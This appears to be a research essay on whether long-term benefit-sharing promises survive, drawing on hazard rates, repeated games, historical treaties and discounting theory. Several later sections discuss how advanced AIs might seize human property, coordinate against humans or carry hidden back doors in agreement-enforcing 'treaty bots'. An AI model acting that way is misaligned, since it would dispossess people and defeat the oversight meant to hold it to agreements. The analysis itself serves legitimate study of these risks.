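As with the mortality of companies, much of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. Gwern and Dickens could both be right, because an organisation can fail in many ways other than a government taking its assets. For a benefit-sharing promise, the lowest rates in the table are too optimistic on their own, since the beneficiaries also lose out if the trustees drift from the original purpose or the trust closes.

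Founders Pledge opened its fund in 2021. According to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), it held about £2 million by its third birthday. The same page offers donors the prospect of multiplying their gifts by 750,000, which is roughly what a 7% return produces over 200 years. A hazard of 0.5% would reduce the expected multiple to about 280,000, and a hazard of 4% would reduce it to about 250. (A 7% return for two centuries is also very optimistic.)

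### Partial losses

Dickens counted only total losses, reasoning that an investor can treat a partial loss as a lower return. This works for expected value. Suppose a fund has a 1% chance each year of losing half its assets. Its expected loss is 0.5% a year, the same as for a fund with a 0.5% yearly chance of losing everything. After 300 years, the expected value of either fund is 22% of what it would have been without these losses.

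The beneficiaries' chances are quite different, though. With a 0.5% risk of total loss, they have a 78% chance of getting nothing. With the partial losses, the fund suffers three shocks on average, and three shocks would leave it with an eighth of its money. It has a 42% chance of keeping at least a quarter of its money and a 20% chance of keeping at least half. If a promise counts as broken once it pays less than half its original value, it is slightly less likely to survive the partial losses than the 0.5% risk of total loss, but if it counts as broken only when payments stop completely, the partial losses never break it.

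Partial losses are also easy to count twice. The long-run return on a world stock index already reflects most of the wars, inflation and nationalisations that hurt shareholders, so an estimate that uses it should not subtract those losses again. The index return does not reflect a loss that falls on one foundation alone.

### A world with advanced AI

Whether these rates still apply depends on what caused the failures. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) attributes the past instability of institutions to causes such as foreign intervention and the ageing and death of leaders. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make institutions far more stable. AI trustees that didn't die and could preserve a founder's intentions exactly might greatly reduce purpose drift.

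A more stable government would not necessarily make a trust safer. Mehmed II's son returned many of the waqf villages that his father had taken, and such reversals usually depend on a change of ruler. If AI allowed one government to stay in power indefinitely, the trust might face fewer shocks but be unlikely to recover from one.

AI could also raise the yearly risk. In 2020 Dickens estimated a 0.001% to 3% chance per year that AI would make existing money useless, through either extinction or extreme abundance. The upper figure is 30 times Dickens's highest estimate for expropriation. Founders Pledge reports that some donors have reconsidered investing for the distant future because AI has advanced faster than forecasters expected.

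We can handle this by giving the old record less weight. If a year in medieval France is a tenth as informative as a year in the future, the 3 shocks in 2,400 region-years count as 0.3 shocks in 240. The starting guess then affects the estimated chance of getting through 300 years much more.

| Weight given to the old record | Starting from an average of 0.5% | Starting from an average of 5% |
|---|---|---|
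| Full | 65% | 63% |
| One-tenth | 51% | 37% |
| None | 40% | 6% |

Someone who thinks that AI makes the past irrelevant therefore has no historical reason to prefer 40% to 6%. Ten years without a shock would not help much either, raising the 40% only to 41% and the 6% to 9%.

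## Why a powerful party keeps a promise, and how AI changes its reasons

Even if AI makes the old failure rates a poor guide, we can ask why powerful parties kept their promises and whether those reasons would still apply. They often kept them because they needed something from the people they were paying.

### Paying for cooperation

Economists model this as a repeated game. Every year the beneficiaries cooperate with the promisor, perhaps by working, lending money or keeping the peace, and their cooperation is worth *v* to the promisor. The promisor then decides whether to pay them the promised amount, *c*. If it ever refuses, they never cooperate again.

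A promisor that always pays gains *v* − *c* every year. One that refuses keeps all of *v* this year and gets nothing afterwards. If *δ* is the weight it gives next year compared with this year, it does at least as well by paying if

(v − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ v,

which simplifies to c ≤ δv.

Suppose *δ* is 0.97. If cooperation is worth 10 a year, the promisor will pay up to 9.7. If machines take over most of the work and cooperation is worth only 1, the promisor will pay no more than 0.97, even if the machines have made it far richer. In the formula, the limit depends on what the promisor would lose by refusing, not on its wealth.

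A fall in *δ* similarly weakens the reason to keep a promise. A ruler with a 40% chance of losing power within a year gives next year a weight of 0.97 × 0.6, or about 0.58, and will give up at most 5.8 for cooperation worth 10.

The mere prospect of automation matters less. If there is a 10% chance each year that cooperation becomes worthless, the limit falls only from 9.7 to about 8.7. A government could therefore pay its citizens generously until machines replaced them and then stop, and its long record of paying would have given no warning. (If everyone knew the exact date in advance, the deal could collapse much sooner. The government would have no reason to pay in the last year, so citizens would have no reason to cooperate in that year, and the same reasoning works backwards to the present.)

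This assumes that the promisor is completely selfish. If it also values keeping its word, or the beneficiaries' welfare, at *g* a year, the limit becomes δv + g. When *v* is close to zero, the limit depends almost entirely on *g*.

### England after 1688

Medieval kings sometimes turned on lenders they no longer needed. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, give the example of Edward I of England, who confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants offered a larger source of funds. They also note a long history of kings defaulting during major wars, when a ruler who might not survive cared less about borrowing again.

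The Stuart kings treated lenders badly even in peacetime. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan year after year. They were not repaid until 1628, after his death.

North and Weingast argue that concern for reputation was too weak to restrain a desperate ruler, and that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, added a stronger restraint. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Because Parliament represented the wealthy, people much like the lenders could block a default. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly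 £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

Critics doubt that the constitution deserves the credit. *Constitutions and commitment* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2002) found that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century, fluctuated with political instability, and moved with Dutch rates. Velde's doubts about Parliament's early commitment support this criticism.

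Cox (2012) argues more narrowly, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, that the key change was that Parliament began granting most taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but William received the customs duties, over a fifth of his revenue, for two periods of six months, then for one, four and five years. Each time, he had to make a new deal with Parliament. Parliament was willing to grant far more on these terms, and by 1700 tax receipts were triple their average for 1665 to 1685.

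Cox measured this by discounting each tax at 10% a year until the date when Parliament could end it. A £1 million tax counts as £910,000 if Parliament can end it after one year, but £470,000 if it has to wait eight. By this measure, Parliament could threaten about 7% of James's revenue and 69% of William's.

Cox also answers the point about interest rates by arguing that lenders who distrust a ruler mostly lend less, since charging a higher rate gives the ruler more reason to default. The amount of lending is therefore a better test of lenders' trust than the interest rate. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693 and almost £30 million of it by 1715.

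This version seems more convincing and fits the repeated game well. William kept dealing with Parliament because he would soon need it again. But the people he had to satisfy were rich and either sat in Parliament or had friends who did. Neither account gives people without money or representation much reason to expect that promises to them will be kept.

### Deals that the powerful can't make

Parliament could restrain the king, but no higher authority could restrain the king and Parliament together. Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that this problem is general, and that people who hold political power can't bind their own future actions because no outside agency is strong enough to enforce their commitments.

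As a result, they may turn down a deal that would leave everyone better off. Suppose a ruler takes 60 out of an economy that produces 100, and sharing power would raise production to 150. The ruler could then receive 70 and everyone else 80. But if the ruler gives up power first, the citizens can stop paying the 70. If the ruler keeps power and promises to take only 70, the citizens have no reason to believe the promise, so production stays at 100.

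*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the basic idea. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more ways than others. In a laboratory, though, the experimenter enforces the commitments.

Power can also shift after a deal, as the economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971. A government that wants a foreign company to dig a mine offers it low taxes. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise the taxes. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, and many of the oil and copper nationalisations of the 1970s fit this pattern.

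With AI, the public may contribute first. It supplies subsidies, grid connections and training data before a company earns enormous profits, and it would get its share afterwards, when the company may need much less from the public.

Powell (2004) worked out in *The Inefficient Use of Power* how fast power has to shift to break a deal. A side's minmax payoff is what it can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. If one side's minmax payoff will rise in a single period by more than the two sides together would save by avoiding a fight, they can't reach an efficient agreement, even if neither is hiding anything.

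Suppose a government and an AI company are dividing future wealth worth 100 today. If the government seized the company now, it would get 60, the company's owners would get 25, and the struggle would destroy 15. In a year the company will be stronger, and a struggle would leave its owners with 55. The company can promise to take less than 55 next year, but it would have no reason to keep that promise. At a *δ* of 0.97, 55 next year is worth about 53 today, so the government can count on at most 47 if it waits. It does better by seizing the company now, although both sides would prefer to avoid the struggle and split the wealth, with 67 going to the government and 33 to the owners.

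If the company's guaranteed share were going to rise only from 25 to 30, the government could get up to 71 by waiting, and a peaceful deal would be possible. But a slow shift could still ruin the promise, because the company could ask for slightly better terms every year, and each time the government might reasonably prefer agreeing to fighting.

Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and in disputes over things that affect later bargaining power. Control of computing power could easily be one of those things.

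### Promises to Native American nations

The United States ratified around 370 treaties with Native American nations before Congress ended the practice in 1871. Many promised annual payments or permanent possession of land to people who would soon lose most of their bargaining power.

The US government still honours one of these payments after more than 230 years. Under the Treaty of Canandaigua, signed in November 1794, it owes the Six Nations of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) $4,500 worth of goods every year, and it still sends them cloth. In 1794 it wanted their friendship to keep them out of its war with a confederation of other Native nations. The confederation had destroyed much of the American army in Ohio in 1791, and the United States still wanted the Six Nations to stay out after its army won an important victory there in August 1794.

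Within a few decades the Six Nations posed no military threat, so a selfish government would have stopped paying. But $4,500 is a trivial sum for the United States, and even a slight wish to keep its word would be reason enough to pay. The payment has also lost more than 95% of its purchasing power because the treaty fixed it in dollars.

The government did break the treaty when keeping it became expensive. It had promised never to claim the Seneca Nation's land or disturb the Seneca on it. In the 1960s it built the Kinzua Dam in Pennsylvania, which flooded about 10,000 acres of that land, roughly a third of the Allegany reservation. About 600 people had to move. The Seneca sued and lost, because Congress had the power to override the treaty. The government later paid them about $15 million.

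A treaty with the Sioux failed much sooner. In 1868, after a war in which the Lakota had made several army forts very hard to hold, the United States agreed to abandon the forts and recognised Sioux ownership of the Black Hills. After prospectors found gold there in 1874, keeping the promise meant giving up far more wealth, and Congress took the hills in 1877. The treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to approve any sale of land, but only about 10% had signed. The Sioux had a veto on paper, as England's Parliament did, but unlike Parliament they couldn't cut off the government's money. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, including interest, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

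Sometimes the government neglected a promise without deciding to break it. Under an 1887 law, it divided much of the reservations' land among individuals, kept the land in trust, and collected the income from grazing, timber and oil for the owners. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued in 1996 because the government couldn't say how much it owed the owners. Officials had lost or destroyed many of the records. The owners couldn't move their money to a better trustee, so officials had little to lose by managing it badly.

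The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion went to the account holders and their lawyers, and $1.9 billion was for buying back plots that had each passed to dozens or even hundreds of heirs. People with little political power could eventually get something from a government that obeyed its own courts, but it took 13 years of litigation over records that went back more than a century.

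These cases are well known, so we can't use them to estimate how often such promises fail. But they fit the model of a repeated game with a little goodwill added. The government kept the cheap promise, broke the ones that became expensive, and neglected the one that nobody could force it to manage properly.

### From philanthropy to kill switches

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control each gives people over the capital, meaning the machines, companies and other assets that produce the income.

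| Proposal | What people would control | What they could do if the money stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Appeal to the donors |
| Universal basic income, a cash payment to everyone | Their votes on taxes and laws | Vote for a different government |
| Public wealth fund | Their votes, in a state that also owns shares | Vote for a government that would use the shares differently |
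| Universal basic capital, with assets for each citizen | Their own shares | Vote the shares or sue the company |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines or buildings | Shut them down |

A public fund that holds shares in a company has an advantage over a tax because it still gets dividends if the company moves abroad. Basic capital goes further by giving people capital directly, so they don't rely on the state to pass on the returns. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that kill switches sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous, and they include them mainly to show how far direct control could go.

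They also ask why the state should hand out capital when people could take cash and buy shares themselves. One reason is that some people might save too little, perhaps because they trusted the payments to continue. Concentrated ownership could also threaten everyone else, especially if the richest owners controlled large numbers of drones. And a large public fund could invest in many private companies that small investors can't buy into.

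The usual argument for going beyond a basic income is that an income is insecure if the people who receive it have no leverage. According to this argument, democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed workers who lived close together and could read, and such workers could also organise strikes. If robots do all the work, a strike achieves nothing, and the state might gradually stop supporting people it no longer needs.

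Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose work it doesn't consider very valuable, including the disabled and especially the old. American pensions also show that such payments don't need much legal protection. In 1960 the Supreme Court held that Americans have no contractual right to Social Security, yet the government has sent monthly pensions since 1940.

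Public support for old and disabled people is a good counterexample to the claim that governments only pay people who work. But old people vote, and the workers who support them have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Anyone could also become disabled. The owner of a robot factory might feel much less likely to end up living on a basic income.

Foreign aid is probably a closer match for a promise to share AI wealth with the whole world. Rich countries spend about a fifth of their national income on social programmes at home and about 0.3% on foreign aid. Many of them accepted the 0.7% target the United Nations set in 1970, but most have never reached it. Recipients can't vote in the donors' elections, and few voters in donor countries expect to need the aid.

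Trammell and Ho describe an even weaker arrangement, in which robot owners depend on one another's cooperation and each insists that the others give something to the public every year. Nobody outside the group would have any leverage. The payments could continue indefinitely, or stop if the owners renegotiated. Trammell and Ho don't know of anyone who proposes relying on this.

More legal control doesn't always mean more leverage. Argentina's savers owned their pension accounts and still lost them to the state. Kill switches would give citizens something closer to the power to strike. In the repeated game, if citizens could shut down machines worth 5 a year to everyone else, a selfish promisor would pay them up to 4.85 a year. But citizens who used the switches would also lose their own income from those machines, and the promisor would have a strong reason to replace the machines with ones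 that had no switches.

### Who would own the robots?

In the past, investment tended to help workers as well as investors. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so when investors bought more equipment, its returns fell and wages rose. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect this to end once machines can replace all labour, because new robots will stay useful however many there are. They expect nearly all income to go to the people who own the robots.

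Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for holdings of publicly traded shares. If all income came from wealth, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for incomes would rise to about 0.75, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing after reaching 0.75, because the rich save more and can buy into fast-growing private companies.

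They also expect slow-spending foundations and family trusts to own a growing share of the world's wealth, perhaps with help from AI systems that can stick to a policy more firmly than people do. American foundations have to spend about 5% of their assets each year, but their returns might be several times higher. A foundation that earned 30% and spent 5% would grow by about a quarter every year. A promise backed by such a foundation could become enormously valuable if the foundation kept it.

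Trammell and Patel see a progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries, as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They think redistribution should be easier in one respect as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to worry about discouraging hard work. But higher returns would let owners shift their investments between countries more quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. Governments would therefore lose some of the bargaining power that, in Vernon's account, they gained once a mine was built.

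Democracy might not last either. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that an elite with a robotic army could put down a revolution without any popular support. They reply that people can have power because they are needed for production or because they could cause great destruction, and that a society could deliberately spread some of this destructive power. This may be true, but giving everyone the means to cause serious damage would create other dangers.

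Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that the scenario assumes people will go on owning things. If AI systems are far more capable than humans, Mowshowitz sees little reason to expect them to respect human property indefinitely, especially on the scale of galaxies. If AIs can legally own property, they will probably invest better than people and end up with nearly everything, even without taking anything by force. Mowshowitz also expects humans to lose the ability to earn wages or threaten violence. Any support for people without capital, from governments or private donors, would then be charity.

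Even a little charity could still provide a lot. If the world economy grew to 1,000 times its present size, 0.1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. In the repeated game, *v* would be zero and *g* would have to cover the whole payment, but the payment could be a tiny part of the promisor's wealth, like the cloth for the Six Nations. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort if people could still enforce it. It would be much riskier to assume that the goodwill would last for centuries, or that nobody would ever want the land and energy that people were using.

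### Why AIs might respect property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi thinks AIs that owned property could have selfish reasons to leave human property alone. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, worth roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi's main answer is that people everywhere would worry that their property would be next, and would stop working and investing. The Bolsheviks seized most property after 1917, and industrial output fell by about 80%.

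An AI that owned shares or machines would have similar worries. Even one that wanted to fill the world with paperclips might rather earn money and buy paperclips than join a risky uprising that would make its own property less secure.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, also proposes property rights for AIs, but relies on repeated trade between AIs and people. As Assadi points out, that requires the AIs to want human labour. Assadi's argument could still work if people produced nothing, because the AIs' reason to behave is their fear of one another.

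A rough calculation shows how strong that fear would have to be. Suppose people own 5% of all wealth, AIs own 95%, and the AIs discount the future at 3% a year. Seizing everything would raise the AIs' holdings from 95 to 100. But if the seizure also gave each AI a 0.2% yearly risk of losing its own property, those holdings would be worth only 3/3.2 as much, or about 94, slightly less than the AIs had before. If people owned half of all wealth, the added risk would have to be 3% a year to deter the same seizure. People's property might therefore be safer if they owned a smaller share. Mowshowitz makes the related point that powerful groups have often expropriated politically weak groups that held a lot of wealth.

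In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan asks why the seizure would frighten AIs, since they could agree to cut out everyone who produces nothing and leave productive AIs alone. Assadi answers that any AI may become obsolete when better ones appear, so none would want to set a precedent for seizing the property of the obsolete. He asks why people couldn't upgrade themselves too, if AIs could avoid obsolescence that way. Filan thinks AIs would be much easier to upgrade, because engineers can inspect and alter them more easily than brains.

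American history seems to support Filan's view. White settlers took most of a continent from Native nations and kept trusting one another's deeds and mortgages, because almost everyone could see who was at risk. Assadi replies that the Cherokee removal of the 1830s was a mistake even on selfish grounds, since it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and so prolonged expensive wars. That may be right, but the longer wars didn't stop the United States from taking the land or becoming rich.

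Assadi names three situations in which the argument fails. One AI might become so powerful that it needs nobody else. AIs might be so good at coordinating that they could seize human property without endangering their own. Or they might agree that only AIs can own things. Assadi therefore thinks property is much safer if AI develops gradually and AIs spend decades working inside human companies and legal systems. Assadi puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI capabilities, driven by AI improving its own software, at 5% to 10%.

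Other forecasters think fast progress is much more likely. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance at over 1 in 3 that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid acceleration of AI progress, begins within ten years.

Giving AIs property would also change what a benefit-sharing promise is worth. Assadi expects AIs to demand wages and developers to depend on the AIs' willingness to repay the cost of training them. A foundation that owned shares in an AI company might then receive only what the AIs agreed to pay.

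### Promises that AI could enforce

AI might also provide the outside enforcer that Acemoglu says is missing. Two governments that distrust each other could jointly build an AI system with the goal of carrying out their agreement, and give it enough military or economic power to do so. Finnveden and colleagues suggest this as a possible solution to commitment problems. The same approach could in principle work for a promise to pay everyone on Earth 1% of AI profits.

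They explain that engineers could help such a system last by storing its instructions as digital data in many places and comparing the copies to correct errors. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is about 0.03%, and the chance that at least three of five are wrong is about 0.001%. A global war could still destroy all the copies at once.

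An AI system could preserve its instructions perfectly and still come to interpret them differently as it learned. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI, telling it only what it needs to know, and asking what it would do. Several copies with slightly different information could vote. A more extreme method would be to stop the AI from thinking about anything that might change its values, or even to halt technological progress.

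Finnveden and colleagues think an institution using these methods could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. Researchers would also have to learn how to give AI systems goals reliably, which they can't yet do. The claim is about what might be feasible, and is not a prediction.

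Assadi discusses "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it, and notes that one party could hide a back door in the system. A party with less technical skill might be unable to find it. In a benefit-sharing promise, the beneficiaries would usually be the less skilled party.

A reliable enforcer would enforce a bad rule just as well. If Benjamin Franklin had left his £1,000 to such a system, the money might still be reserved for small loans to young married craftsmen. A dictator could use the same technology to make sure nobody ever shared the wealth. Finnveden and colleagues warn that locking in bad values could be a permanent catastrophe, and suggest designing an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes, could change. That would bring back some of the risk that voters or their representatives would cancel the promise,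 but it would also let them correct a mistake.

Beneficiaries would have a much better chance of getting an enforcer for the promise while the promisor still needed their work, votes or consent. If the enforcer worked, it would keep the promise in force even after they lost that leverage. An owner who is already secure has no selfish reason to help build an enforcer that would take away some of the wealth. Forethought suggests that if people settle other star systems, and those systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. A promise to share them later would then depend on the owners' goodwill.

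## Valuing a distant promise when discount rates are uncertain

The historical estimates of yearly risk range from 0.05% to nearly 5%, and AI could push the true figure towards either end. Averaging the plausible rates and calculating with the result badly underestimates a promise's chance of surviving for centuries, sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Average the chances, not the hazards

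Suppose a promise has a constant hazard of 0.1%, 1% or 5% a year, each equally likely. Its chance of lasting 300 years is then 74%, 5% or almost nothing, depending on which hazard is true. The average of those chances is 26%. Using the average hazard, about 2.03% a year, would wrongly give a chance of 0.2%, because the promise has one of the three hazards, not their average.

If there were 300 promises, a hundred with each hazard, about 74 of the safest hundred would still be in force after 300 years, along with 5 of the middle hundred and none of the riskiest. That makes 79 out of 300, or 26%.

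The certainty-equivalent hazard for 300 years is 0.44%, the single hazard that would give the same 26%. It is lower for longer periods because the riskiest promises fail early and then stop affecting the average.

| Years | Average chance of survival | Chance at the average hazard | Certainty-equivalent hazard | Share of the average from the safest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 1.82% | 40% |
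| 100 | 43% | 13% | 0.85% | 71% |
| 300 | 26% | 0.2% | 0.44% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 1 in 680 million | 0.21% | Over 99.9% |

The choice of method hardly matters over ten years, but over 300 years, 94% of the promise's expected value comes from the possibility that its hazard is 0.1%. Halving the 0.1% hazard would therefore raise the promise's chance of lasting until 2326 by 4 percentage points, compared with only 0.02 points for halving the 5% hazard.

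Someone who finds the promise still in force in 2126 should lower their estimate of its average hazard from 2% to about 0.4%. This is the Lindy effect that Ord describes.

### Weitzman's formula

In 1998 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proposed the same kind of averaging for interest rates. If the interest rate is *r*, a pound due in *t* years is worth exp(−*rt*) today. If *r* could take several values, each with probability *p*, Weitzman averaged the values of exp(−*rt*) and then found the single rate that gives the same answer:

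R(t) = −(1/t) ln Σ p exp(−rt),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over all the possible rates. This is the certainty-equivalent rate. As Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, explain, it starts at the average of the possible rates and falls over time towards the lowest of them.

*Declining Discount Rates*, by Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, gives an example in which the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The certainty-equivalent rate is 3.96% for a payment due in one year, 1.69% for one due in 100 years and 1.17% for one due in 400. For £1 million due in 300 years, discounting at the average rate of 4% gives about £6. Weitzman's formula gives about £24,900, half the payment's value at 1%. The 7% case contributes less than a tenth of a penny.

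Weitzman later replaced the short list of rates with a gamma distribution, the curve used earlier for the rate of common shocks. If the possible rates have an average of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, the formula becomes

R(t) = (μ²/σ²) × ln(1 + σ²t/μ)/t.

This is gamma discounting. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2009) adds a term for risk aversion, and setting that term to zero gives the formula above. With an average rate of 6% and a standard deviation of 3%, *R* falls to 3.7% after 100 years and 2.3% after 300. It keeps falling towards zero because a gamma distribution always leaves some chance of a rate very close to zero.

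The British and French governments have adopted discount rates that decline with the time horizon. As of 2014, according to Cropper and colleagues, the British Treasury's certainty-equivalent rate fell from 3.5% to 2% after 300 years, and the French government's fell from 4% to 2.2%. On the Treasury's schedule, £1 million due in 2326 is worth about £2,500 today instead of £28, before allowing for the chance that nobody pays it.

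### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

Christian Gollier, an economist at Toulouse, reversed the argument in 2004. Weitzman had brought the future payment back to the present. Gollier carried today's cost forward to the date of the payment, which means averaging exp(*rt*) instead of exp(−*rt*):

R(t) = (1/t) ln Σ p exp(rt).

Averaging future values across the possible discount rates gives an effective rate that rises over time towards the highest of them. With equal chances of 1% and 7%, the effective rate for a payment due in 300 years is 6.8%, which makes £1 million worth about 0.15p today. Weitzman's method averages present values instead and, with the same probabilities, gives about £25,000, roughly 16 million times as much.

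*Discounting in an Uncertain World* (Buchholz 2014) shows that the two formulas calculate different amounts. Weitzman's gives the average amount someone would have to invest, after learning the rate, to produce exactly £1 million in 2326. That takes £49,800 at 1% and almost nothing at 7%, so the average is £24,900. Gollier's gives the amount someone would have to invest now, before learning the rate, to produce £1 million on average. That amount is 0.15p, which would grow to about £2 million at 7% and to 3p at 1%.

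A benefit-sharing promise could raise either question. Weitzman's applies to a company that promises to pay a fixed sum in 2326, because it must raise that sum whatever returns turn out to be. Gollier's applies to a foundation that invests a fixed sum now and pays out whatever it has earned, so its beneficiaries could get £2 million or 3p.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together by considering how much people would need the money. An extra pound has more value, which economists call marginal utility, to someone who is poor. If returns are 1% for three centuries, people in 2326 will be far poorer than if returns are 7%. An investment that pays £2 million if they are rich and 3p if they are poor is therefore a bad way to help people in 2326, even though it pays £1 million on average.

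Their solution weights the probability of each case by marginal utility. They assume that people in each case save sensibly, so that nobody could gain by moving a pound from one date to another. Marginal utility today therefore equals marginal utility in year *t* multiplied by exp(*rt*). The correct weight is marginal utility today in Weitzman's formula and marginal utility in year *t* in Gollier's. With those weights, both formulas give the same discount rate, which falls over time towards the lowest possible rate.

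In this example, Weitzman's and Gollier's approaches give the same answer if utility is logarithmic, meaning that doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of welfare. People then consume the same amount today whichever rate is true, so Weitzman's weights stay equal and the answer is still £24,900. In 2326, an extra pound adds about 66 million times as much welfare in the 1% world as in the 7% world. Putting those weights into Gollier's formula also gives £24,900.

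*Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?* (Gollier, 2009) shows that Weitzman's original formula is exact only in this logarithmic case. If marginal utility falls faster than in this case as people get richer, the correct rate is even lower.

Buchholz finds the reweighting "rather ad hoc" and thinks the formula should depend on the decision. For a promise meant to help people, though, it seems reasonable to give more weight to cases in which they would be poor.

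Gollier (2016) later criticized gamma discounting more broadly in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, arguing that no standard account of social welfare generally supports the rule, because it ignores the link between interest rates and how wealthy people will be. The rule is also equivalent to a hypothesis about interest rates that Gollier says financial data contradict, and people who follow it will later want to reverse their own plans. Gollier calls the rule short-termist because, although it gives the distant future more weight than a constant rate does, the correct rates are lower still if good or bad growth tends to persist.

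### Why hazards are simpler

The overall chance that a promise is still in force in 2326 is the average of its chances under each possible hazard rate, weighted by how likely each rate is. This is ordinary probability, and it doesn't depend on how rich anyone is. Averaging interest rates is more puzzling because an interest rate is a price for moving money between dates, so it matters who has the money and when.

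We could still copy Gollier and average exp(*ht*). With hazards of 0.1%, 1% and 5% a year, the result for 300 years is about 1.1 million. Someone who had learned the hazard would have to make that many promises, on average, to expect one to survive. The figure doesn't give the chance that a particular promise survives.

Combining an uncertain hazard with an uncertain interest rate is harder because the two may be related. Suppose the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and the hazard 0.1% or 5%. If the two are independent, £1 million promised for 2326 is worth about £9,200 today. If the low interest rate always comes with the low hazard, it is worth about £18,400. If the low interest rate always comes with the high hazard, it is worth less than a penny.

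That last combination is plausible because a stagnant economy could both keep interest rates low and make governments more likely to seize a trust. A promise that tends to fail in the possible futures where people are poorest is worth much less than an estimate based on its average chance of survival.

### The uncertainty has to last

All of these results assume that the true rate never changes. If the hazard were drawn again every year from 0.1%, 1% and 5%, good and bad years would mostly cancel out over three centuries. The certainty-equivalent hazard would be 2.01% over any number of years, and the promise's chance of lasting 300 years would be about 0.2%, as it is at the average hazard. Cropper and colleagues make the same point about interest rates, and Gollier found in a 2009 article that independent yearly returns give a flat discount rate.

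There are many possibilities in between.

| How often the hazard is redrawn | Chance of lasting 300 years |
|---|---|
| Never | 26% |
| Every 100 years | 7.8% |
| Every 50 years | 2.7% |
| Every year | 0.2% |

Which row applies depends on what makes a promise risky. If the risk depends mainly on who is in power, it may change every few years or decades. If it depends on something more permanent, such as whether any government can resist a large pool of money for long, the first row fits better.

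Gollier and Weitzman give a good reason to think that some of the uncertainty is permanent. Even if a rate keeps returning to its long-run average, nobody knows exactly what that average is or can learn it by waiting a few years. The same is true of hazards. The yearly risk might vary a great deal with politics, but historians would still disagree about whether it averages 0.1% or 1%.

### What buyers pay for the distant future

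Most bonds mature within 30 years, so their prices are little help in estimating how people value a payment in 2326. Home prices in Britain and Singapore are more useful, because some buyers there own a home forever (a freehold) and others own it for a fixed term, often 99 or 999 years (a leasehold). The difference in price between a freehold home and an otherwise identical one with a 100-year lease is what buyers will pay for the use of the home after the first century.

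*Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) found that 100-year leases sold for 10% to 15% less than similar freeholds, and leases of 125 to 150 years sold for 5% to 8% less. Leases of more than 700 years sold for the same price as freeholds. Tenants paid similar rents for both kinds, which suggests that the homes themselves were similar.

If the discount rate is *r* and rents grow at *g*, a lease of *T* years should sell for less than a freehold by a fraction exp(−(*r* − *g*)*T*). Housing has returned 7% to 9% a year after inflation. Even with a return of 6.5% and rent growth of 2%, a 100-year lease should sell for only about 1% less than a freehold. The actual gap was larger, which implied that buyers were discounting payments more than a century away at less than 2.6% a year. That rate includes compensation for any risk buyers saw that the state would take the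 property, so they must have thought this risk was fairly low.

The finding now looks weaker. In *Rates of discount past*, Silva and Szumilo (2026) repeated the British part of the study with public records and got the same basic result. But the link between lease length and price disappeared when they compared homes in the same building or leases with the same original length. Shorter leases may therefore have been cheaper for reasons other than their length.

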